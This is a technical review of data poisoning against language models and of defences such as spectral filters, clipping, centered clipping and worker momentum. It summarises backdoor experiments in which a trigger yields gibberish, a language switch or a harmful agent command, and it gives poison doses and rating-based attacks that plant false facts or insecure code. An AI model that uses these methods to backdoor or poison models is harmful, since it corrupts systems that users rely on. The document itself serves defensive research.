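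RandEigen also protected BERT against a backdoor. The backdoor worked on every test input when the server took a plain average, and on 6.6% of them with RandEigen. In two further tests, the adversary could only poison examples in an ordinary training set of digit images and could not send gradients directly, which is closer to a hostile user's position. Those attacks succeeded 87% and 93% of the time without a defence, and 4.2% and 3.1% of the time with one.

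None of these experiments tested an attack adapted to RandEigen. Lee and colleagues partly attribute its success to the changed stopping rule, because the attack of Choudhary and colleagues aims just below a fixed threshold that RandEigen doesn't have. They also warn that an attack might do harm without moving the average much in any single step, and that their method would not cover such an attack.

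RandEigen succeeds, but it removes many honest gradients in the process. In the earlier example, the spectral filter used squared distances, and 98% of the points it removed were poison. RandEigen's rule uses the distance itself, and about 46% of the points it removed in the first pass would be poison. There are many honest points near the centre, and squaring the distances makes them a much smaller share of the points removed.

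Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, found a similar proportion in language models. They fine-tuned models with up to 410 million weights on 30 clients' data. Some clients used text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that reveals which model wrote the text, and the server used RandEigen to keep the pattern out of the final model. With 2 watermarking clients, RandEigen removed 96.5% of their updates, but 48% of all the updates it removed came from clean clients. With 9 watermarking clients, the proportions imply that it also removed more than a third of the clean updates. Even so, the final model's loss rose by only 0.34% at most.

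In most of these tests the clean clients trained on text by people and the watermarking clients on text from a model, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. When all clients used model-written text and the watermark was too weak to bias the choice of words, 60% of the marked updates survived and 93% of the removed ones were clean. Random removal would give the same 93% if 2 of the 30 clients were marked, as in the main test. The filter therefore discarded updates even when there was no watermark bias to detect. It removes whatever differs consistently from the majority, including harmless differences such as a watermark.

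These models are small by current standards. The largest has less than 1/2,000 as many weights as Composer 2's base model, and each test used at most 100 gradients per step.

### Clipping and the geometric median

If the spectral filter takes too much computation, a trainer might clip each example's gradient to a maximum length before averaging, or take the geometric median of the gradients. With either method, the error per step grows with the square root of the dimension. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) works out how this error affects the finished model.

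His theorem concerns linear regression and logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of the inputs. There are H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D weights. If

D ≥ 169·H²/P²

then for any target model the adversary picks, there is almost certainly a set of P poisoned examples that makes this model a resting point of training. At a resting point the clipped mean or geometric median of the gradients is zero, so training that arrives there goes no further. Solving for the poison gives

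P/H ≥ 13/√D

The required ratio of poisoned to honest examples falls as the model grows, which is the opposite of a dimension-free guarantee. The theorem also requires a very large honest sample, H ≥ 6,272·D·ln D:

| Weights D | Sufficient ratio of poisoned to honest examples | Honest examples the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.3% | 87 billion |
| 1 billion | 0.041% | 130 trillion |
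| 1.04 trillion | 0.0013% | 180 quadrillion |

#### How the poison wins

Each example's gradient pulls on the geometric median with the same strength. Suppose P poisoned examples fit the adversary's target model perfectly. Their gradients at that model are zero, so they hold the median at zero against any pull of strength up to P. The H honest examples pull away from zero because the target model is wrong about them, but they pull in nearly random directions. Only a small part of each pull, of order 1/√D for a model with D parameters, points back toward the true model, and the rest cancels out. Hoang proves that the total honest pull is at most about 13H/√D, so that many poisoned examples are enough to keep the model at the adversary's target.

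The constant 13 is conservative. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, a direct calculation gives an average honest pull of about 0.8/√D per example when the sample is large. A poison ratio of 0.08% would then be enough for a million weights, and 0.0025% for a billion.

Hoang's experiments with two other simple aggregators also showed damage at very low poisoning rates. One was the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate. With 5,000 honest examples and up to 5,000 weights, two poisoned gradients seriously harmed a linear regression. As the model used more of its inputs, its error first fell and then rose, and with more poison, the number of inputs that gave the lowest error was smaller. In these tests the adversary set the poisoned gradients directly, which is easier than finding examples that produce them.

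#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires isotropic inputs, meaning that no direction is special, and real data are not isotropic. It proves only that training would stay at the adversary's target, not that it would get there. It also needs 130 trillion honest examples per round, which no company has. Hoang gives a version that doesn't need such a large sample, but it requires P to be at least 728·√(H·ln D). For a billion weights and a billion honest examples, that is about 105 million poisoned ones, or roughly 10%.

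Hoang offers only an informal argument for neural networks. If a network has D weights and chooses among C possible answers, the required poison ratio should be of order √(C/D). Ignoring constants, this is 0.03% for a language model that has 1.04 trillion weights and chooses each next token from 100,000 possibilities. Hoang expects the true requirement to be higher, because a network's gradients are not isotropic.

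Hoang also suggests that large models may be impossible to defend with any reasonable aggregator, and concludes that in very hostile settings, such as language processing, models should not exceed billions of weights. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that broad. In linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs, let t be the distance between the current weights and the true ones. The honest gradients then have an average of length t, and their standard deviation is at most 1.4t in any direction. The error of a spectral filter is of order √ε times that standard deviation, so for small enough ε it is less than t, and following the filtered gradient still moves the weights towards the true ones. The number of weights does not affect this comparison, provided the sample is as large as Hoang's theorem already requires. His result is a strong argument against using aggregators that take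 little compute in large models, but whether a spectral filter can protect those models depends on the sample size and the effective rank.

### Filtering internal representations

Another way to reduce the number of dimensions is to filter a neural network's internal representations instead of its gradients. These representations are lists of numbers that the network computes from each input and that later layers use to produce the output. In a large language model, such a list might have 4,096 entries, so its covariance matrix would have only 17 million. With a million examples, the sampling error is at most 0.064σ, which is below the 0.1σ error from 1% poison.

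Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, applies the idea of the spectral filter to these lists. The trainer trains the network on all the data, computes each example's representation in a late layer, finds the directions in which the representations vary most, and flags the examples that lie far out along them. Hopkins and colleagues explain that this can work because the late representations in a well-trained network reflect what an input means, so poisoned examples with a different meaning from the clean ones should lie in a direction of their own. SPECTRE, from 2021, first makes a robust estimate of the honest covariance and rescales the representations so that the honest data vary about equally in every direction. This helps when the poison lies along a direction in which honest examples vary little, a case that SEVER handles badly.

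The filter relies on the model's representations, which were trained partly on the poisoned data. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an adversary who changes only the network's final decision leaves the representations intact, but one who distorts the representations can make poisoned and clean examples look alike. The filter then has no guarantee, and they call defending against such attacks an open problem. Discarding examples with a high loss fails for the same reason. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 attack called Drupe that tries to make poisoned and clean examples statistically indistinguishable in representation space.

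A trainer who updates a deployed model could compute the representations with the previous version, which has not been trained on the new data. That would prevent the current round's poison from distorting the representations used to detect it, but poison from earlier rounds could still have shaped the previous version.

Even undistorted representations omit information that matters when a model trains on user feedback. In Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, the gradient for a suggestion depends on the code, the suggestion and whether the user accepted it, but the representation depends only on the code and the suggestion. An adversary who rejects good suggestions in ordinary code therefore reverses the gradient without changing the representation, so no filter on representations can detect the attack.

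## What share of poisoned data do language models withstand in experiments?

The guarantees for the spectral filter and SEVER depend on the contamination rate, ε, but experiments since 2025 indicate that this rate does not determine whether a backdoor attack on a language model works. If it did, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more data. For example, an adversary who needed to poison 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens.

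### Backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, training them from scratch on general text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smallest on half and twice that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each set and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

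The poison taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The test was perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, and the backdoor took hold at a similar stage of training in small and large models. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, which gives these shares of the training data:

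| Weights | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.007% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.0003% |

Poisoning 0.0014% of the data failed in the smallest model, but poisoning one-ninth of that share worked in the largest. The study tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. The largest model has only about 1/80 as many weights as the base model of Composer 2.

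In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. However, poison packed densely into a few batches took more examples to work. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate update steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

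Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time once it had seen between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those examples were 5% to 9% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.05% to 0.09% of a dataset of 100,000. The formula that fits these runs is

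success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset 100 times as large takes only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered far more. With 1,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned ones were enough at the highest setting, compared with 90 at the lowest.

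Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But an adversary who attacks again in every round could undo such repairs. Souly and colleagues say they did not show that a backdoor would survive the realistic training used to turn a model into an assistant.

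### Why the theorems do not rule out backdoors

These results are compatible with the theorems. As with SEVER, a bound on the average loss over honest data hardly limits how a model behaves on inputs that almost never appear in those data, and it limits the model less as the trigger gets rarer.

Let q be the probability that an honest input contains the trigger, and let Δ be the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model does on honest data than the best model. Splitting the honest inputs into those with the trigger and those without gives

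Δ = (1 − q)·Δ_other + q·Δ_trigger

Suppose that the poisoned model does no better than the best model on ordinary inputs, so Δ_other is at least zero. Then

Δ_trigger ≤ Δ/q

Let M be the loss at stake, meaning the extra loss on a triggered input when the backdoor works fully. A bound on Δ rules out the backdoor only if

Δ < q·M

For example, if M = 10 and the excess loss Δ is 0.01, which is roughly SEVER's bound at 1% contamination in a well-behaved problem, the guarantee excludes only backdoors whose trigger appears in more than one honest input in 1,000. To exclude a backdoor whose trigger appears once in a billion honest inputs, Δ would have to be below 0.00000001. If honest users never type the trigger, q is zero and no positive bound on the average loss excludes the backdoor.

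The same conclusion follows from counting only the examples that contain the trigger. Poison makes up a share

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)·q)

of them. This exceeds one half, the breakdown point, as soon as the trigger is rarer in honest data than the poison is in the whole dataset. With q = 0 it is 100%, however small ε is. Honest documents without the trigger hardly push back on the weights that link the trigger to the gibberish. The total push therefore depends on how many poisoned documents the model has read, which would explain why the count matters and the share does not.

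A spectral filter would probably miss poison this rare. If the average poisoned gradient lies a distance m from the average honest gradient, the poison adds about ε·m² to the variance in that direction. In the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents are a fraction ε = 0.0000016 of the data, so m would have to be about 790σ for the added variance to equal σ², the variance allowed for honest gradients.

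### What changes the dose

Clean data can even help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer only in German had written 5,000 of the lists in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up such a trait from another copy's output. After training on these 5,000 lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

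Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and regularisation makes it blame the task. Clean lists without the name show that the task is not responsible. If the clean data are of the same kind as the poison, the model shows a fraction

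L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

of the trait when it meets the trigger in conversation. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c describe how strongly regularisation resists changes tied to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. As n_c grows, the last term vanishes and L depends only on n_p, as a near-constant count would require.

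Unrelated clean data did not strengthen the backdoor in this experiment, and about 500 poisoned lists were necessary even among 100,000 clean ones. Once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw no such decline, although their 250 poisoned documents must have been spread much more thinly. Still, honest users of a product send the kind of similar, trigger-free data that strengthened the backdoor here. A trainer who checks suspicious data by fine-tuning on it alone could also find nothing wrong with it.

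More complex backdoors seem to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining could make an agent run a harmful command in response to a trigger, even after three stages of clean training. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With an artificial string as the trigger, it reached only 10.5% in the largest model. The 92.7% rate implies that a single attempt succeeds at least 8% of the time on average.

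The attack still had some success against the largest model at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the data.

The larger models in *Gaperon* (2025), an English-French suite, were also no more resistant to poisoning than the smallest. The training data included 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two triggers that switch the output language. The triggers worked over 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion weights and over 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion.

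### Facts and habits changed through user ratings

Experiments with poisoned ratings come closest to the situation of a hostile user of a self-updating model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what someone could do with only prompts and up- or downvotes. Such a user can choose prompts that make a false answer likely and then upvote it. The researchers simulated these ratings, mixed them into a public dataset of ordinary feedback, and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, on the mixture. For most runs they used KTO, a method that learns from individual up- and downvotes.

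With 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, the model changed in three ways:

- It chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before.
- It chose false financial news in 81% of such questions, compared with 34% for a model trained without poison.
- It left out a security check on web connections in 60% of the programs it wrote.

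Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely moved.

Diluting the poisoned ratings with honest ones did little. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, a share of 1%, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the weights in one direction, while the honest ones push in unrelated directions and don't cancel them. A spectral filter is designed to detect a consistent push, so it might do better here than averaging, but the study tested no defence.

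The planted facts appeared much less often when the model had to answer freely. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers in every run with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The insecure code carried over better to free answers, probably because the model already knew both ways of writing the program and only had to prefer one. This suggests that ratings can change a coding assistant's habits more easily than its knowledge.

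The training method also mattered. DPO learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. With DPO, the paper reports 11% for two-option questions and 5% for free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 65%.

### Flipped preference labels

Under strong contamination, an adversary can reverse other people's votes, and so can do more damage than one who can only add ratings. At the start of DPO training, reversing the label of a preference pair exactly reverses its gradient. If a randomly chosen fraction f of the pairs have reversed labels, the average gradient shrinks to (1 − 2f) times the length it would have with no reversals. Reversing 10% of the labels leaves 80% of that length, and reversing 50% leaves none.

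Non-random flips can do more damage because they can affect more than half of the pairs of one kind while staying rare overall. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips whose probability depends on the pair. As the flipped share rose, every existing method predicted people's preferences much less accurately, and DPO and the related method SimPO were the most sensitive. Methods designed for noisy labels were moderately robust. The paper's own method, which estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, did best.

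Theoretical results differ on how many corrupted labels an adversary needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of the label flips needed to steer a reward model, the separate model that many systems train to predict people's preferences, towards a chosen target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews a 2025 proof that an adversary who can only add preference pairs may need a large poisoned set, as well as attacks that flip a small, well-chosen subset of labels.

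One experiment did find a threshold expressed as a share of the data. According to Clarke and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every kind of request. They trained the language model against a reward model, so the poison had to corrupt the reward model first, which may explain why the attack needed so much poisoned data.

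### Opinions planted in web text

Planted opinions differ from backdoors because honest text discusses the same subject, so q is not close to zero and the honest examples counteract the poisoned ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights with small amounts of text that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the sentence with the planted preference, in pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped names.

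Without poison, the largest model favoured the planted side 52.5% of the time. That share rose to 63.7% with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned and 71.2% with 0.01%, then levelled off at 71.5% with 0.1%. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, only 2 to 3 percentage points of the shift remained, whatever the share of poisoned tokens.

Here too, the number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share. The models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the smallest model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million weights at 0.001% trained on about 280,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The shifts were similar despite a tenfold difference in share, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

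Most text that an adversary plants on the web never reaches a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the survival rate for comments under web pages by inserting them into stored copies of pages, without touching any live site. They multiplied three measured shares:

- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had a comment section.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
- 5.5% of the pages with these comments passed the filters for form, language and quality.

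The product is 0.13%. At that rate, an adversary would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final data. However, the comments averaged 37.5 words, about 3% of the length of a poisoned document in the study by Souly and colleagues, so 250 surviving comments would contain much less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. The 0.13% estimate may also be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored copy does not show.

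Most of the losses come from filters that evaluate whole pages and would have discarded them anyway. Pages with genuine comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Feedback sent directly to a product doesn't pass through a web crawl, so the product's maker can't rely on this estimate.

### General degradation

Poison that makes a model worse at everything competes with all the honest data, so its share should matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that a fraction ε of poison moves the weights by an amount of order ε if the loss is smooth and the clean model is at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Near such a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is of order ε², and doubling the poison roughly quadruples it.

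SEVER's bound for a similar problem is of order ε, which is much larger than Halder and colleagues' result when ε is small. SEVER's bound is larger because it has to cover an adversary who places poison further out as it gets rarer, whereas Halder and colleagues keep the poison the same and shrink its share. SEVER's adversary can move the average by order √ε, and the damage grows with the square of that shift, so it is of order ε.

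In Halder and colleagues' pretraining runs, the loss on clean text grew as a power of ε, the poisoned share of the data, but the exponent was not the 2 that the ε² rule predicts. It was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and during training. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme data points could produce such an exponent. In a simplified regression model where the chance of a value above t falls as 1/t⁴, the damage grows as ε^1.5 when data are plentiful, but as ε^0.67 when the number of weights grows in proportion to the data. At 1% poison, ε^1.5 is 0.001 and ε^0.67 is 0.046, ignoring constant factors. If language models behave like this regression, small doses of poison do much more harm when there are too few examples per weight, but applying the result to language models is a large extrapolation.

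The low doses of poison that suffice for backdoors hardly change a model's general ability. The poisoned 4-billion-weight model of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes much higher doses, with models of 3 and 7 billion weights pretrained further on data that was 10% to 100% poison. Late in training, the models could still give the planted false answer but justified it with repetitive or unrelated text. The paper attributes this to the models forgetting their earlier instruction training. Continued pretraining may cause such forgetting even with clean data, so the result doesn't establish a harmful dose.

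### Measured doses

The doses below are the ones researchers tested, and most are larger than necessary for an attack to work, so they are not safe limits. The percentages are shares of tokens for pretraining, of examples for fine-tuning, and of ratings or preference pairs for feedback.

| Harm | Training | Dose | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Pretraining, 4 billion weights (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% | None visible on benchmarks |
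| General degradation | Further pretraining, 3 and 7 billion weights (*Layer of Truth*) | 10% to 100% | Incoherent explanations late in training, perhaps from forgetting |
| Shifted opinion | Pretraining, 1.3 billion weights (Graf and colleagues) | 0.001% | 11 points towards the planted side, 2 after instruction tuning |
| Shifted fact, two options | User ratings, 7 billion weights (Hillel and colleagues) | 100 ratings (1%) | False news chosen 73% of the time, 34% without poison |
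| Shifted fact, free answers | User ratings, same model | 5,000 ratings (50%) | False answer 16% of the time |
| Shifted coding habit | User ratings, same model | 200 ratings (10%) | Insecure code in 60% of programs |
| Backdoor, gibberish | Pretraining, 13 billion weights (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents (0.00016%) | Worked; 100 documents failed |
| Backdoor, change of language | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 examples (0.05% to 9%) | Worked over 80% of the time |
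| Backdoor, change of language | Fine-tuning, 8 billion weights (Clarke and colleagues) | 5,000 examples (4.8%) | Worked 72% of the time; 0% without clean data |
| Backdoor, harmful command | Pretraining, then clean training, 4 billion weights (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% | Worked within 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts |
| Backdoor, any harmful request | Preference data with a reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | Below about 5% | Failed |

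## What happens to the tolerable rate when a model updates again and again?

The theorems so far, and most of the experiments, concern a single dataset. A self-updating model trains on one dataset after another, for about 1,750 rounds a year at the pace of Cursor's five-hour loop. A robust aggregator leaves a small error in each round, and an adversary can push that error in the same direction every time.

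### How a small error per round adds up

Let e(t) be the distance, after t rounds, between the model's weights and the weights that would be best for honest data. For simplicity, each round takes one gradient step of size η. Suppose the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction (μ is a curvature here, not a mean). A small step along the exact honest gradient then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ. But the aggregator's estimate of the gradient can be off by b = Cσ√ε, the order of error that no method can avoid under bounded covariance, where C is a constant. This moves the weights by up to ηb in the wrong direction, so

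e(t+1) ≤ (1 − ημ)·e(t) + ηb

This is the recursion that Prasad and colleagues solved for robust gradient descent, with κ = 1 − ημ and an error per step of β = ηb. Their limit on the final distance, β/(1 − κ), becomes

e = b/μ

The step size cancels out, so smaller steps slow the drift but don't reduce its final size. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) finds an error floor with one part from bias and one from random noise, and only the noise part shrinks with the step size. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) quotes a bound of the same form for unpoisoned data with heavy tails, but that floor shrinks as the sample grows, while the floor from poisoned data does not.

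With ε = 1%, Cσ = 1, η = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the error b is 0.1. This error shifts the weights by up to 0.001 per round, and they settle within 1 of the honest optimum. If the loss has no curvature, nothing pulls the weights back, and T rounds can move them by Tηb. The table compares the two cases for weights that start at the honest optimum. The last column gives the contamination rate that would limit the drift without curvature to 1.

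| Rounds T | Drift with μ = 0.1 | Drift without curvature | Rate that limits the drift without curvature to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,750 (about a year of five-hour rounds) | 0.83 | 1.75 | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.0001% |

If the loss has curvature μ, the drift stays within a distance E as long as the share of bad data ε is at most (μE/(Cσ))², however long training lasts. Without curvature, the limit over T rounds is (E/(TηCσ))², so ten times as many rounds make the tolerable rate 100 times smaller.

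Both cases probably occur in the same language model, in different directions. Honest users send ordinary requests, so the loss curves upwards in the directions that affect ordinary answers, and general degradation should level off. If honest users never type a backdoor's trigger, the loss on their data is flat in the directions that affect only triggered answers, and each round's poison adds to the last. This drift wouldn't continue forever, because the gradient of a poisoned example shrinks once the model has learned it, but by then the attack has succeeded.

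### Uneven batches

The recursion uses the same ε in every step, but the share of poison in a batch varies by chance. With 10% poison overall and batches of 32 examples, the average batch contains 3.2 poisoned ones. The probability of nine or more is the sum of

C(32, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9³²⁻ᵏ

over k from 9 to 32, where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of 32. This comes to 0.33%. About one batch in 300 is therefore at least 28% poison, and a run of 10,000 steps would include about 33 of them.

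A method can also fail in many batches even when the overall rate is within its limits. The theorem behind RandEigen, for example, covers rates up to 1/12, and three poisoned examples in a batch of 32 exceed that. If 5% of all examples are poisoned, 21% of such batches contain three or more. Larger batches solve this because the poisoned share varies less between them. With 3,200 examples per batch and 10% poison overall, the share typically varies by half a percentage point.

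An adversary can also choose when to send the poison. Suppose they can replace 1% of the data across 100 rounds, which equals one full round of data. If they spread it evenly, the error is up to 0.1Cσ in each round and 10Cσ in total. If they put it all into four rounds, at 25% each, the error is up to 0.5Cσ in each and 2Cσ in total. Spreading the poison allows a larger total error because the error grows with the square root of the rate. But concentrating it does more damage if it reaches the breakdown point. The same adversary could replace half the data in two rounds and cause an unlimited error, so a trainer needs to limit the poison in every round as well as the average.

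### The moving baseline

A filter identifies unusual points by comparing them with a baseline, such as the data it accepted earlier or the previous model's representations. If earlier poison has shifted this baseline, new poison looks less unusual.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes how far an adversary can shift a simple self-updating system that looks for attacks on a web server. The detector turns each request into a list of numbers and flags any request farther than a radius r from the average of those it has accepted. It updates this average as new requests arrive, to follow changes in normal traffic. An adversary who wants a particular malicious request to pass can send harmless ones that lie just inside the radius, on the side of the malicious one. Each harmless request moves the average and the accepted region in that direction,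 so the next can lie a little farther out.

If the adversary sends all the traffic, the number of requests needed to move the detector's average depends on how much past data the detector keeps. Suppose it starts with n honest requests and never discards any data. After i planted requests, the average has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it by five radii takes about 147n requests. But this detector also adapts very slowly to real changes. If it instead gives the latest n requests most of the weight, the average moves by i/n radii, and moving it by five radii takes only 5n requests.

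When the adversary controls a fixed share ν of the traffic, honest requests pull the average back. The expected displacement D, in radii, then follows

D(i+1) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)·D(i) + ν/n

This is the drift recursion with step size 1/n, curvature 1 − ν and bias ν. However long the attack lasts, the displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, which is 0.053 when the adversary sends 5% of the traffic and 0.11 when they send 10%. If the detector compared every request with a fixed centre, the limit would be ν. The moving baseline therefore multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − ν), which is only 1.05 at a 5% share but 5 at 80%.

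The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. As the accepted region moves, some honest requests fall outside it, the detector rejects them, and the pull back towards the true centre weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest requests, it returns to a saved safe state and stops learning for a while. The limit on the displacement is then

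(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

or 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%. To use this safeguard, the operator must know how many of the rejected requests are honest, which is easiest with a set of requests that the adversary could not influence.

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 genuine web requests and 20 kinds of malicious ones. The malicious requests lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so the formula implies that an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, and the adversary failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

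These limits are measured in radii. For the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian data in the spectral filter's example, the radius would have to be about 100 standard deviations, so a displacement of 0.053 radii is about five standard deviations. A distance check stops the drift from growing with time, but the error still grows with the dimension.

A language model's own answers are also part of the baseline. If earlier rounds have taught a coding assistant to prefer an insecure library, it will suggest that library to honest users, and some of them will keep the suggestion. These interactions count as honest data because the adversary did not choose them, but they reinforce the earlier poison. In the recursion, this lowers μ, the rate at which honest data undo the damage.

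### Why aggregators need memory

An aggregator that handles each round separately can't get below the recursion's floor. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that for every method that ignores which participant sent which gradient, as all memoryless methods do, there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at least of order εσ²/μ, however many rounds it runs. The recursion gives the same order. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ in every direction, weights b/μ from the optimum have an excess loss of b²/(2μ), which equals C²σ²ε/(2μ), or 0.05 in the example above.

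The adversary succeeds by hiding a small, consistent push within the honest gradients' random scatter. No single round reveals it. Over many rounds, however, the scatter of an honest participant's gradients averages out, while the push does not. Karimireddy and colleagues use this in a method called worker momentum. Each participant sends a running average of their gradients,

m(t) = (1 − β)·g(t) + β·m(t−1)

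where g(t) is the new gradient and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, and the variance of the honest vectors falls by a factor of at least 100. Their spread σ falls at least tenfold, and so does the error that poison can hide behind it. In the example, the floor would drop from 1 to about 0.1, provided the weights change so little over those rounds that the old gradients are still relevant. If the trainer also uses smaller steps and longer averages the longer training lasts, the average squared gradient falls as

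√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + ε) )

for n participants and T rounds, ignoring constants. This goes to zero as T grows, so the floor disappears.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the idea by training an image classifier with 25 participants, five of them hostile in most tests and 11 in one. Under an attack that accumulates over time, every robust aggregator without memory lost a lot of accuracy. Momentum generally improved all of them. Their own aggregator, centered clipping, gave the best results. It limits how far each vector can lie from the previous round's result and then averages the vectors. The theorem for centered clipping covers contamination rates up to 10%, but its bound on the squared error has a constant of 4,000 and depends on the variance among honest participants summed over all directions, so it is not dimension-free.

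They also show that some robust aggregators are consistently biased even without an adversary. In one example, honest values follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. A trainer who replaces the average with the median underestimates the mean by 0.24 in every round, and the recursion turns this error into drift, just as it does with poisoned data.

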